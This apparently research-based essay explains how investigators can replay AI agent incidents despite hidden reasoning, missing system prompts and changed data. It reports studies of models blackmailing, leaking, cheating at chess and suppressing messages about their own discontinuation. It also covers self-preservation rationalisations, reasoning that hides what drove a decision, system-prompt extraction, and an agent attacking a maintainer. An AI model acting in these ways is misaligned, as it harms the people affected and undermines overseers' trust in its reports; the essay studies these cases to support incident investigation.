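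A summary also leaves out most of the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that Claude's hidden reasoning on programming contest problems from Codeforces was about five times as long as the summaries. The paper also found artifacts consistent with a less capable model summarising a more capable one. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so a summary may cover how the model approached the problem in more detail than how it chose an action.

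The effect on a replay depends on which sentences of the reasoning are missing. *Thought Anchors* (2025) introduced ways to find the sentences in a model's reasoning that most influence what follows. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used one of these methods, which scores each sentence by how much attention the model gives it when writing much later sentences. In reasoning from a small open-weight model, many high-scoring sentences were plans or reflections on the work so far and added no facts or calculations. A summary of the main points could easily omit a remark like "wait, I should check the date first", even if that remark changed what the model did next.

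Even a complete and accurate summary is text that the model didn't write, and models often give such text little weight. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or leak information as a whistleblower. They inserted sentences that might discourage the model, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern, at the five most influential points in its reasoning. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs. All three kinds had almost no effect on how often the model went through with the blackmail or leak.

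The researchers then had the model generate its own candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects than the handwritten ones, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences left the text around them unchanged, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. Handwritten and model-generated sentences changed the model's immediate plan about equally often, 64.7% and 67.4% of the time. But the model often overwrote the handwritten sentences soon afterwards, and they hardly changed its final decision.

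This suggests that a replay with a summary will understate the influence of the original reasoning. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment used single sentences that argued against what the model was about to do, whereas a summary usually supports it. A summary could also overstate that influence. If the original reasoning wavered for pages and the summary states only the conclusion, the model may act on the summary more readily than on the original.

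A summary is more useful as a source of hypotheses. If it mentions a refund rule, the investigator can edit the rule in the visible context, resample, and see whether the refund rate changes.

### Letting the model reason afresh

The simplest substitute is to send only the visible context and let the model reason again. This gives the action's average rate across new reasoning. How far that is from the rate in the logged run depends on how consistently the model reaches the same conclusions.

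Researchers can study this directly in open-weight models, whose reasoning is readable. The method that Macar and colleagues take from *Thought Anchors* goes through the reasoning sentence by sentence. For each sentence Sᵢ, it keeps everything before it, has the model continue many times from that point, and selects the continuations whose new sentence Tᵢ means something different. It then compares the final actions:

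importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of actions with the original sentence in place, and A′ is the action after resampling. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

Macar and colleagues applied this to four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model. For each model, they took 20 reasoning texts that had led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A text of 50 sentences therefore takes 5,000 continuations.

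Under the basic measure, every kind of sentence looked about equally important. But a model often writes a deleted thought again a few sentences later, so deleting it once doesn't show what would happen without it. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the thought no longer came back, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then measured importance again, using only continuations in which the thought never returned. This time planning sentences, such as one proposing to email the victim a threat to expose his affair, stood out because they were hard to remove and had large effects once they were gone.

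For a hosted model, then, fresh reasoning is a good substitute if the action came from a thought the model has nearly every time. If the action came from an unusual thought, the replay will seldom reproduce it, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the log is missing something else. The reproduction check gives a hint about which case applies. If the model repeats the logged action in 95 of 100 runs with fresh reasoning, the action didn't depend on anything specific to the original reasoning. A rate of 3 in 100 could mean that the original reasoning was unusual or that the replay has the wrong system prompt.

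The effect of missing reasoning also depends on the branch point. OpenAI trained its older models to work without reasoning from earlier turns, so a replay from the start of a turn matches their training. In the middle of a series of tool calls, a model without its reasoning sees a list of its own actions with no record of why it took them. A bug in Claude Code once cleared earlier thinking on every turn, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. An investigator who drops the reasoning mid-task could see similar behaviour and mistake it for the cause of the incident.

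In a more careful version, the investigator restarts the model from a point before it wrote the missing reasoning, supplies the recorded tool results, and discards every run whose visible steps differ from the log. The remaining runs contain new reasoning that led to the same steps, which is closer to the original than reasoning chosen without regard to what the agent did. But if each of five steps has a 50% chance of matching, only about 1 run in 32 is kept. Those runs show the range of reasoning that fits the log, so the investigator still can't tell exactly what the model wrote.

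### Deleting a fact the model has already reasoned about

A counterfactual replay has a further problem if the investigator removes a fact the model has already reasoned about. The encrypted block may still contain that fact, so the model may still have access to it even when it no longer appears in the visible context.

In its security advice, Anthropic tells customers who remove secrets, personal data or injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where that text first appeared.

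A fact can also influence the reasoning without appearing in it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and chose 40 where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, they found a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

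They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first part of that reasoning and let the model finish, 100 times for each cut-off point. The hint no longer appeared anywhere in the context, but the more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. This shows that a deleted fact can still influence the model through earlier reasoning that never mentions it. The researchers had selected questions on which the hint worked, so the results don't measure how common this is.

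So the investigator has to decide whether to keep, drop or regenerate the reasoning the agent wrote after the fact appeared, and each choice lets them answer a different question.

In an invented example, an agent that manages a company's servers reads a ticket with the comment "nobody uses this machine any more". Over the next few steps it reasons about the comment, looks up the machine's traffic, sees that it is low, and deletes the machine. The comment was wrong. An investigator wants to know how much it contributed to the deletion, and runs the replay in three ways.

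| Earlier reasoning | Deletes the machine, comment present | Deletes the machine, comment removed | Effect of removing the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original block kept in both arms | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Block dropped from both arms | 45% | 15% | −30 points |
| Reasoning regenerated from the step where the agent read the ticket | 70% | 10% | −60 points |

With the reasoning block kept, the comment has little effect because the model had already concluded that the machine was unused. The −6 points are the comment's direct effect, meaning what it added at the last step beyond its influence on the earlier reasoning. This figure would be relevant if the investigator were considering a filter that hides such comments just before a deletion.

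With the reasoning block dropped, −30 points is the comment's effect on a model that can see the ticket and the traffic figures, but without its earlier reasoning about them. The agent was in that position during the run only if the server had already discarded its reasoning, in which case this is the right comparison.

Regenerating the reasoning measures the comment's total effect, including everything it led the model to think and do afterwards. People usually mean this effect when they ask whether the agent would have deleted the machine if nobody had written the comment. This option takes the most compute and is the hardest to run, because the agent may make different tool calls and someone has to supply their results. It also shows what typically happens when an agent reads this ticket, and the logged run may have been unusual.

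An investigator using a recent hosted model can easily get a fourth estimate by accident. In the unedited arm, the server accepts the reasoning block, and the agent deletes the machine in 90% of runs. In the edited arm, the server detects the changed context and drops the block, so the rate is 15%. The apparent effect is −75 points, larger than any of the three above, but 45 of those points come from losing the reasoning and only 30 from removing the comment. Dropping the block from both arms corrects this and gives the second row of the table.

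The providers' checks also limit which of the three replays an outsider can run. Where Anthropic's check applies, any change to the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message rules out the first replay. OpenAI's slightly looser check, on GPT-6.2 and later, removes reasoning if someone inserts or edits content before it, but not if they only delete a whole item. An investigator could therefore delete an entire message and keep the later reasoning, but would lose that reasoning by removing one sentence from the message.

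Adding text at the end is compatible with both checks. The investigator could append a message saying that the comment was mistaken and see whether the agent still deletes the machine. This would show how the agent responds to a correction, which is useful for preventing a repeat, but not what the agent would have done if it had never read the comment.

### What length and token counts reveal

Even if no substitute works, an investigator can still estimate how much the model reasoned. The log may include the provider's token count, and if it doesn't, the length of the encrypted block gives an approximation.

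The most detailed analysis is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), for which a programmer examined 6,852 session files from their own Claude Code logs and had Claude write the report. Across 7,146 thinking blocks with both readable text and a signature, text length and signature length had a correlation of 0.971, so a linear fit on signature length accounts for about 94% of the variation in text length. Signature length could therefore be used to estimate the length of the thinking after the readable text disappeared from the logs in March 2026. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 600 after March 12, and most of the fall came before the text disappeared.

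These estimates probably understate the amount of reasoning. The readable text is a summary, so the correlation was most likely between the length of the encrypted reasoning and the length of its summary. That supports using signature length to compare amounts of reasoning, but not to count the characters the model wrote.

The report also attributes worse work to shorter thinking. The number of files Claude read for each one it edited fell from 6.6 to 2.0 over roughly the same period. But the programmer was also expanding from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more, across additional projects, so the logs can't separate the effect of shorter thinking from that of the different workload.

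Someone investigating a single incident can still learn a little from the length of the reasoning. If a log shows 40 reasoning tokens before a large payment, the model didn't deliberate at length at that step, although it may have done so earlier. If a step has no thinking block, there may be no reasoning to recover, but the investigator would first need to rule out that the operator's software deleted the block. Anthropic notes that Claude skips thinking on requests it finds simple, and that some models go straight to a tool call when the operator's settings force one.

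An investigator can also filter replays by the length of their fresh reasoning. If the original step used 6,000 reasoning tokens, the investigator can look separately at the replays that used between 5,000 and 7,000. If the model deletes the machine much more often in those replays than in shorter ones, the average over all replays probably understates how likely the original run was to end in deletion. Length is a weak filter, though, because the model could spend 6,000 tokens arguing for the deletion or against it.

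Length can also expose a bad recovery. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* compared a recovered text with the summaries only if its length was within 5% of the count the provider had reported. A text that fails this test is incomplete or padded, but an invented text could still pass by having the right length. Green showed that length can reveal something about the content if someone designs the original request for that purpose, but an investigator looking at a finished run can't change the request.

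### Why raw reasoning can misstate the cause

If the provider hands over the full raw reasoning, the investigator can run the replay with the correct r and also read what the model wrote about its reasons. The replay is more trustworthy than the model's account, because reasoning can affect an action without correctly describing its cause.

The reason a model gives sometimes has little effect on what it does. In the blackmail scenario, the models often wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which would lead a reader to conclude that they acted to save themselves. When Macar and colleagues resampled these sentences, the thought disappeared for good after one to four attempts. It was the easiest kind to remove in all four models, and removing it changed the distribution of actions by only about 0.001 to 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence.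 For a yes-or-no action with a rate near 50%, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. The researchers suggest that these sentences mostly rationalised the decision after the fact, and that the models blackmailed because they had noticed their leverage and planned to use it. The result covers one fictional scenario and four open-weight models, so it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive elsewhere.

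The reasoning can also leave out something that mattered, as it did with the professor's hint. The hint worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model starts to doubt itself, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A reader can't easily notice that such doubts are missing.

Another experiment by the same group shows how a stated reason can be real but incomplete. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using the same résumé under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. They picked eight prompts on which the model's answers varied. On average, 46% of the answers favoured an interview. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 reasoning texts, then resampled once from every sentence to see which kinds of statement changed the decision.

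Calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, made rejection much more likely, so overqualification may be a real cause of a rejection that cites it. But the candidate's name affected which considerations appeared in the model's reasoning, and this kind of bias is almost never mentioned there. An investigator with a single transcript would see a sensible objection and have no reason to look further. The name's influence shows up only when someone changes the name and runs the model many times.

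Hosted models raise similar doubts. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that Claude Opus stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of 18 hidden reasoning texts on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model may have remembered the answer or worked it out without writing down the steps, so the written derivation may not show how it found the answer. This small sample can't establish how often the same thing happens when an agent decides to issue a refund or delete a server, but it is a reason not to treat even complete reasoning as a full account of how a model reached its decision.

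An investigator who has the raw reasoning should therefore test a stated reason like any other part of the context. If the agent wrote that it was deleting the machine because traffic was low, the investigator can change the traffic figure and regenerate the reasoning from that step. With an open-weight model, they can also resample the sentence until the thought no longer reappears. Alternatives generated by the model are better than handwritten ones, because a handwritten sentence may have no effect even when the model's own version of the same thought would have changed the outcome.

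## Which instructions are missing from the user's log, and can they be found?

Testing a stated reason this way works only if the replay includes the instructions the agent was following. In another invented case, a customer asks a support agent for a refund. The agent refuses, saying the account has a fraud flag. The customer's transcript mentions the flag but doesn't include the operator's system prompt, which contains a rule against paying refunds. An investigator replays the refusal 100 times with the flag and 100 times without it.

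| System prompt in the replay | Refusals with the flag | Refusals without the flag | Effect of removing the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, including the rule | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 | −1 point |
| The same prompt without the rule | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | −60 points |

An investigator who works from the transcript gets the second row and concludes that the agent refused because of the flag, which is the reason the agent gave. But the first row shows that the agent would refuse this customer 95% of the time even without the flag, so getting it removed would almost certainly not help.

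Nothing in the incomplete replay reveals the error. The model repeats the logged refusal in 70 of 100 runs, which makes the reproduction check look reassuring, and the 60-point effect is far larger than its 95% margin of about 11 points.

The flag has little effect when the rule is present, partly because there is little room for refusals to increase. If the agent already refuses 95% of the time without the flag, the flag can add at most 5 percentage points. Odds, here the number of refusals for each refund paid, don't have this ceiling. Taking the counts as true rates, the flag raises the odds of refusal from 10:90 to 70:30 when the rule is missing, a factor of 21. When the rule is present, it raises them from 95:5 to 96:4, a factor of about 1.3. If the factor were still 21, the agent would refuse more than 99% of the time, so the flag does matter less when the rule is present.

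Even with the full prompt, an investigator could go wrong by removing one thing at a time. Removing the flag alone lowers the refusal rate by 1 point and removing the rule alone lowers it by 26, but removing both lowers it by 86. The Shapley value, which Shah uses to divide credit between steps, would assign 55.5 points to the rule and 30.5 to the flag. Almost all of the flag's share comes from its effect when the rule is absent, but the rule was always present for this customer.

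### What the agent reads but the user doesn't see

The s in the formula includes text from several authors. Who holds that text depends first on whether the agent ran through a provider's API, the interface for developers' software, or in a consumer app such as ChatGPT. A developer using the API writes the system prompt and can log it. In a consumer app, the provider is also the operator, and the user's export contains the conversation but not the instructions around it.

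Replaying an app conversation through the API can therefore leave out a lot of the text the model originally received. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison, who collects system prompts on his blog, quoted a notice from the one for Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, Anthropic had suspended access to two other models in June because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. This happened after Claude's training, so Claude knew about it only from the notice. A developer replaying a user's question about the suspension through the API would have to include the notice too.

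Providers may also add text to API requests. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" and got the correct date back. The model answered in French when Willison added a system prompt asking it to, so the developer's prompt hadn't replaced the hidden text. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, lists prompts that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, inserts before API requests. However, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green concluded that neither Claude nor the GPT-5 models had a system prompt when used through the API. OpenAI may have changed its practice between the two tests, or the hidden text may have been too short or too well guarded for Green to find. A correct date is good evidence that hidden text exists, while a failure to extract any is weaker evidence that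 it doesn't.

Tool descriptions can also contain rules, such as when to use a tool. Sometimes a user sees a tool call but not the instruction that prompted it. For example, Claude Code often fetches a particular index of Anthropic's documentation when someone asks how one of its features works. Willison intercepted its system prompt and found an instruction to do this.

The harness can add reminders during a run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a "goal" command that keeps it working until it judges the goal complete or runs out of its token budget. According to Willison, the feature depends mainly on two prompts that Codex automatically inserts at the end of a turn. Someone asking why the agent kept working so long would need those prompts as well as the user's original request.

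Memory from earlier sessions is harder to reconstruct because the agent may have written it. OpenClaw agents start each session by reading files that describe who they are and what they have done, and they can edit those files. After an incident, the files on disk may therefore differ from what the agent read beforehand.

Finally, two users of the same product may receive different instructions or settings on the same day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the agent worse. Each affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed thinking made one of them harder to reproduce. An investigator who replays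 a run under their own account could fail to reproduce a user's problem for similar reasons.

| Layer | Who holds it with direct API use | Who holds it in a consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Text the provider adds | Provider | Provider |
| System prompt | Developer | Provider, which may publish it |
| Tool descriptions | Developer, or provider for built-in tools | Provider |
| Harness reminders | Whoever runs the harness; anyone, if its code is open | Provider |
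| Memory | Developer or operator, in files or a database | Provider |
| Experiment assignments | Whoever ran the experiment | Provider |

### Where to find the missing text

The best source for the missing instructions is the full request that the operator's software sent to the provider. When the provider doesn't store a conversation, that software has to resend the transcript with each request, so the operator had its own instructions, tool descriptions and reminders at every step. It can supply them if it logged the requests. The provider received the same text and knows what it added itself. If it kept both, it may be the only party with the complete context.

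If the request is missing, an operator that keeps its prompts under version control, which records each edit and its date, can look up the wording from the time of the incident. But an edit doesn't always go live on the date it was recorded. In July 2025, Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* described xAI's process for updating its public collection of prompts as manual and "clearly not adequate for the job".

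Published prompts help mainly with consumer apps. Anthropic's archive of chat prompts goes back to July 2024, and Willison has converted it into a format that shows the changes between versions. The Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for Google DeepMind's or Meta's frontier systems in its late 2025 comparison, and none for OpenAI's in that summer's edition. Published prompts are often incomplete. The summer edition cites Willison's observation that Anthropic's public version left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. SpaceXAI (xAI's current name on GitHub) publishes Grok's prompts mostly as templates, which a program fills in before the model reads them, so an investigator may have the right template but not the text that filled it in.

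If the harness is open source, its prompts are often in the code. Anyone can read the instructions in Codex, including a rule for GPT-5.5 against mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Mistral's Vibe, another coding agent, keeps its main prompts in separate text files. Claude Code is closed source, but it runs on the user's computer, so Willison could intercept its prompt. With either method, the investigator needs the version that ran during the incident, because a prompt from a month later may already include the fix.

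Some Claude models check the context that precedes a thinking block. If the log includes a thinking block from one of these models, the investigator can use that check to tell the real prompt from a near copy, but not to recover a prompt they don't have.

### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Asking a model for its hidden instructions is the easiest way to look for them, but the model may make them up. When Green tried this through the API, GPT and Claude models readily claimed to have system prompts and, when pressed, invented plausible ones. Kimi 2.6, the model Green used to run the tests, reported a breakthrough each time, but the results turned out to be bogus.

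A model can also recite a real prompt that isn't its own. In July 2025 a user asked xAI's Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and got a message that it couldn't be shown. When the user asked whether the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, the model said yes. Willison later reported that this might have been a display bug, because other users got text when they asked for a different format. But Grok 4 Heavy can search the web, so that text might have been the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

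An extracted prompt is more believable if repeated attempts produce the same text. Willison tried several ways of getting ChatGPT's instructions for "study mode", a tutoring feature, and accepted the result because it was the same every time. A model is unlikely to invent the same long passage in separate conversations, although it could repeat a leaked copy it had found or memorised. A fact in the text that the model could hardly have known otherwise, such as today's date, is even better evidence. An investigator can test the extracted text in a replay, but shouldn't report a result that depends on it as if the operator had supplied the prompt.

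### Grok in May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Someone who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an explanation of "white genocide", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them were deleted.

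At first, outsiders could see only Grok's replies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gave a general explanation, that language models reflect the people who program them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how CNBC reproduced the behaviour and asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, which Grok denied. CNBC couldn't see the instructions, but its test probably still included them because it used the live product. This is a good reason to rerun an incident quickly, before the operator changes anything.

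More than a day later, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". It promised to publish its prompts and review future changes. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company never disclosed the text that caused the trouble. The article also reports Grok's account that its prompt included an instruction to accept the narrative as real and reflect it even in unrelated answers. That account fits what happened but contradicts Grok's reply to CNBC. Without the original text, an outsider can't use a replay to check xAI's account or either of Grok's.

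The July incident is more useful because xAI named particular sentences. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added a line to its published prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could support them. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) connected the posts with this update, and Willison's best guess at the time was that this line and a neighbouring one were the root cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* notes that xAI removed the line on the evening of July 8. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts".

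In its explanation a few days later, the company named different text. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI found that a software update late on July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, which is the same idea as a counterfactual replay. They identified three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging.

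Willison pointed out that none of these passages had appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. An outsider who replayed the incident with the published version would have tested the wrong instructions. Removing the "politically incorrect" line might have made some difference, and the outsider could then have blamed that line. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the line was back in the public prompt by the middle of the month, so xAI evidently no longer thought it had to be removed.

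xAI found that the tone instruction made Grok echo earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. So the users' posts did matter, as Musk's explanation suggested, but the hidden instruction made them matter more. A replay without that instruction would probably understate the thread's influence. In the refund example, by contrast, the missing rule makes the flag look far too important. An investigator therefore can't correct for a missing prompt by assuming that its absence always inflates effects or always shrinks them.

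xAI's account is still the company's own, and it gave no rates with and without each passage. Willison also quotes an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt when similar changes wouldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. The two explanations are compatible. Removing the passages may stop the behaviour in Grok, while adding them to another model may do nothing, because the effect depends on the model's training as well as its instructions.

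Unwanted behaviour can arise without a hidden instruction. In the same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when the model was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction to give independent analysis. If that account is right, an investigator would have found no instruction telling Grok to consult Musk.

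### The matplotlib agent's instruction file

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it under a policy that requires human involvement in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name.

Shambaugh wrote *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* before anyone had seen the agent's instructions, and it gives two possible explanations for the post. A person might have ordered it, or written an instruction to retaliate into the agent's "soul" document, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. Or harmless-looking instructions might have led to the post. Shambaugh imagined that an operator had described the agent as a "scientific coding specialist" and kept OpenClaw's default advice to have opinions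 and be resourceful, and that the agent then took the rejection as an attack on its identity.

The operator later came forward anonymously and released the file, which Shambaugh published in full. It was more combative than Shambaugh had imagined. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AIs who tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. It also included the rule "Don't be an asshole" and contained no order to attack anyone. The operator described the project as a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

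With this evidence, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human pretended to be an agent. The estimate is based on details such as 59 hours of continuous activity, two long posts written too quickly for a person, and the difference between the agent's style and the operator's. The file made it more plausible that the agent acted on its own, but Shambaugh notes that an anonymous operator could have invented the file.

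Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear who wrote it. The misspelled line "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human, but other lines look like AI writing, and the file included an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. A version history would have shown when each line was added and perhaps who added it. Authorship matters for responsibility because the operator may have set up a combative agent or left a milder one to rewrite itself.

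It matters less for a replay that starts at the rejection, because that replay tests what the agent did with the file as it stood then. One commentator whom Shambaugh quotes suspected that the lines about being a god and free speech led the agent to attack. An investigator could test this by removing each line and counting how often the agent still writes an attack. But the file is only part of the context. The operator also sent short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, which may have affected its memory. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything. The investigator won't know which model to run unless someone recorded which one wrote the post.

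### How much the wording matters

An investigator usually has only partial information about the prompt. An employee may remember that it told the agent to avoid refunds, or the operator may have a version from a week earlier. How useful such information is depends on which differences in instructions change the agent's behaviour.

The largest recent measurement is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, explicitly discouraging misbehaviour, and telling it to act independently or consult people.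 Renaming the tag around the model's reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers had tuned the settings until models misbehaved, so the effects may differ in ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that an investigator should first find out what goal the agent had and how much independence the operator gave it.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found a similar contrast. *Read and Ignore* describes how they put ten mostly small or older models in charge of simulated public-service files. Under open instructions such as "Do what you want," only 18.7% of runs produced a document or a self-chosen task. When the instruction was to summarise the files, 86.0% did. Pointing the agent to the files and asking it to "see what needs doing" changed little, with 19% of runs producing something, compared with 17% for the same models under the open instructions.

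Replacing the missing instructions with a generic prompt may make a replay look more complete, but it is unlikely to help, because the replay is close to one with no prompt. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gave models money to divide between themselves and someone else. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." mostly changed their choices only slightly. Grok's system prompt made Gemini, GPT and Llama models substantially more generous, while Claude's system prompt had no significant effect.

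Small changes can also matter when they alter what the task seems to allow. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would cheat at chess by secretly using a chess engine. An earlier experiment had asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", and an agent told to do that might reasonably think that an engine is allowed. When the researchers instead asked agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players", cheating fell sharply. Across the tests, adding reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. These edits were to the task prompt, but an investigator can't always predict the effect of a system prompt instruction from its meaning either.

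Some instructions have effects too small for routine tests to catch. One of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints was an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop in performance. An average drop of 3% would seldom explain a particular incident, but the effect on a few tasks could be large.

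These results all concern how often a model does something, but wording can also change the difference that a counterfactual replay measures. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested this with 224 profiles of simulated people, each under two housing conditions. It calculated how housing changed outcomes such as overdose for each person, then repeated the test with a paraphrased prompt and checked whether the difference had the same sign. For overdose, the signs matched in 100% of profiles with DeepSeek v3.2, 49.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.1% with GPT-OSS-120B. Not every mismatch was a reversal, because a change from no difference to a small one also counted. For public injecting, the signs matched in 100% of profiles with Claude but only 74.6% with DeepSeek, so no model was reliably unaffected by the paraphrase.

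Replays can be consistent and still differ from the original run if the reconstructed instructions are worded differently. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose 20 genes from the same data using two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they got the same prompt, but the lists from the two prompts barely overlapped. An investigator who has reconstructed a refund rule from an employee's memory could likewise get a steady refusal rate that differs from the rate under the original rule, so it's worth trying more than one plausible wording.

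## What can be restored once web pages and databases have changed?

A replay with the right model, reasoning and instructions can still go wrong if the agent works with current data. Suppose an investigator reruns the support agent from the refund example a week later, connected to the shop's real order database. The agent looks up order A173, sees that the shop has already refunded it, and declines to pay. The investigator might conclude that the original refund was a fluke, but the agent declined because the database now includes that refund.

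### What the agent saw, could have seen and changed

To avoid this mistake, the investigator has to separate what the agent saw during the run from what it could have seen and from what it changed.

| Environment state | In the refund example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | The order's price and delivery date | The logged tool results |
| What it could have seen if it had acted differently | The customer's refund history, which it never opened | A copy of the database from that day |
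| What its own actions changed | The order's status and the customer's balance | A copy from just before the action |

During a run, a model learns about its environment only through the text and images in its context. Logged tool results can therefore be enough for a replay that samples only the next action, even if the database they came from has since been deleted. The investigator can also change a detail in a logged result, such as a delivery date, and resample.

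The log contains tool results only for the calls the original agent made, so it is not enough when the replayed agent makes a new one. The result of a new call depends on both the call and the state of the environment. If a replayed agent has a 90% chance of repeating the next logged call at each step, the chance that it still matches the log after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Even an identical tool call can require a new result if the environment has changed. Suppose the original agent checked the customer's balance and then paid the refund, while the replayed agent pays first and checks afterwards. The refund has already changed the balance by the time the replayed agent checks it, so the recorded balance is out of date. Software that looks up recorded results by tool name and arguments would still return the old balance.

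### Tool results missing from the log

A log can also fail to show what the agent saw, for example when the harness shortens a tool's output before the model reads it. According to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), harnesses either cut long output to a fixed length or save it to a file and give the model a pointer or a short preview. If the log contains the full output, a replay that uses it gives the model information the original agent may never have read.

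The paper tested how much it matters how an agent receives a tool's output. Its agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry and can produce reports of more than 800,000 characters. Some agents received the report directly in the tool result, while others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often. So an investigator should reproduce the form of the output as well as its content.

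The researchers also searched every tool result for the correct value, to distinguish agents that never saw it from agents that saw it but gave a different answer. An investigator can search for a refund rule or a warning in the same way. The researchers reran all 11,007 simulator calls too. Rerunning calls is a practical way to recover missing output when a tool depends only on its input, but a web search depends on much more.

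Software outside the harness can also shorten output. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the programmer alexeyondata lists rtk, a tool that compresses command output before the model reads it and reportedly cuts token use by 60 to 90 percent in typical Claude Code sessions. A separate recording of the terminal might therefore contain several times as much text as the model received.

Hosted tools, which run on the provider's servers, leave a different gap. OpenAI's *WebSocket events* lists several kinds of data that a response omits unless the customer asks for them.

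| OpenAI tool | What the customer has to request |
|---|---|
| Code interpreter | The output of the code the agent ran |
| File search | The search results, including the retrieved text |
| Web search | The addresses of the sources |
| Computer use | The addresses of the screenshots |

Suppose a support agent runs a short program to calculate a fraud score, gets 0.97 and refuses a refund. If the requested output is missing, the log contains the program and the refusal but not the score. The investigator can rerun the program if its input data still exists.

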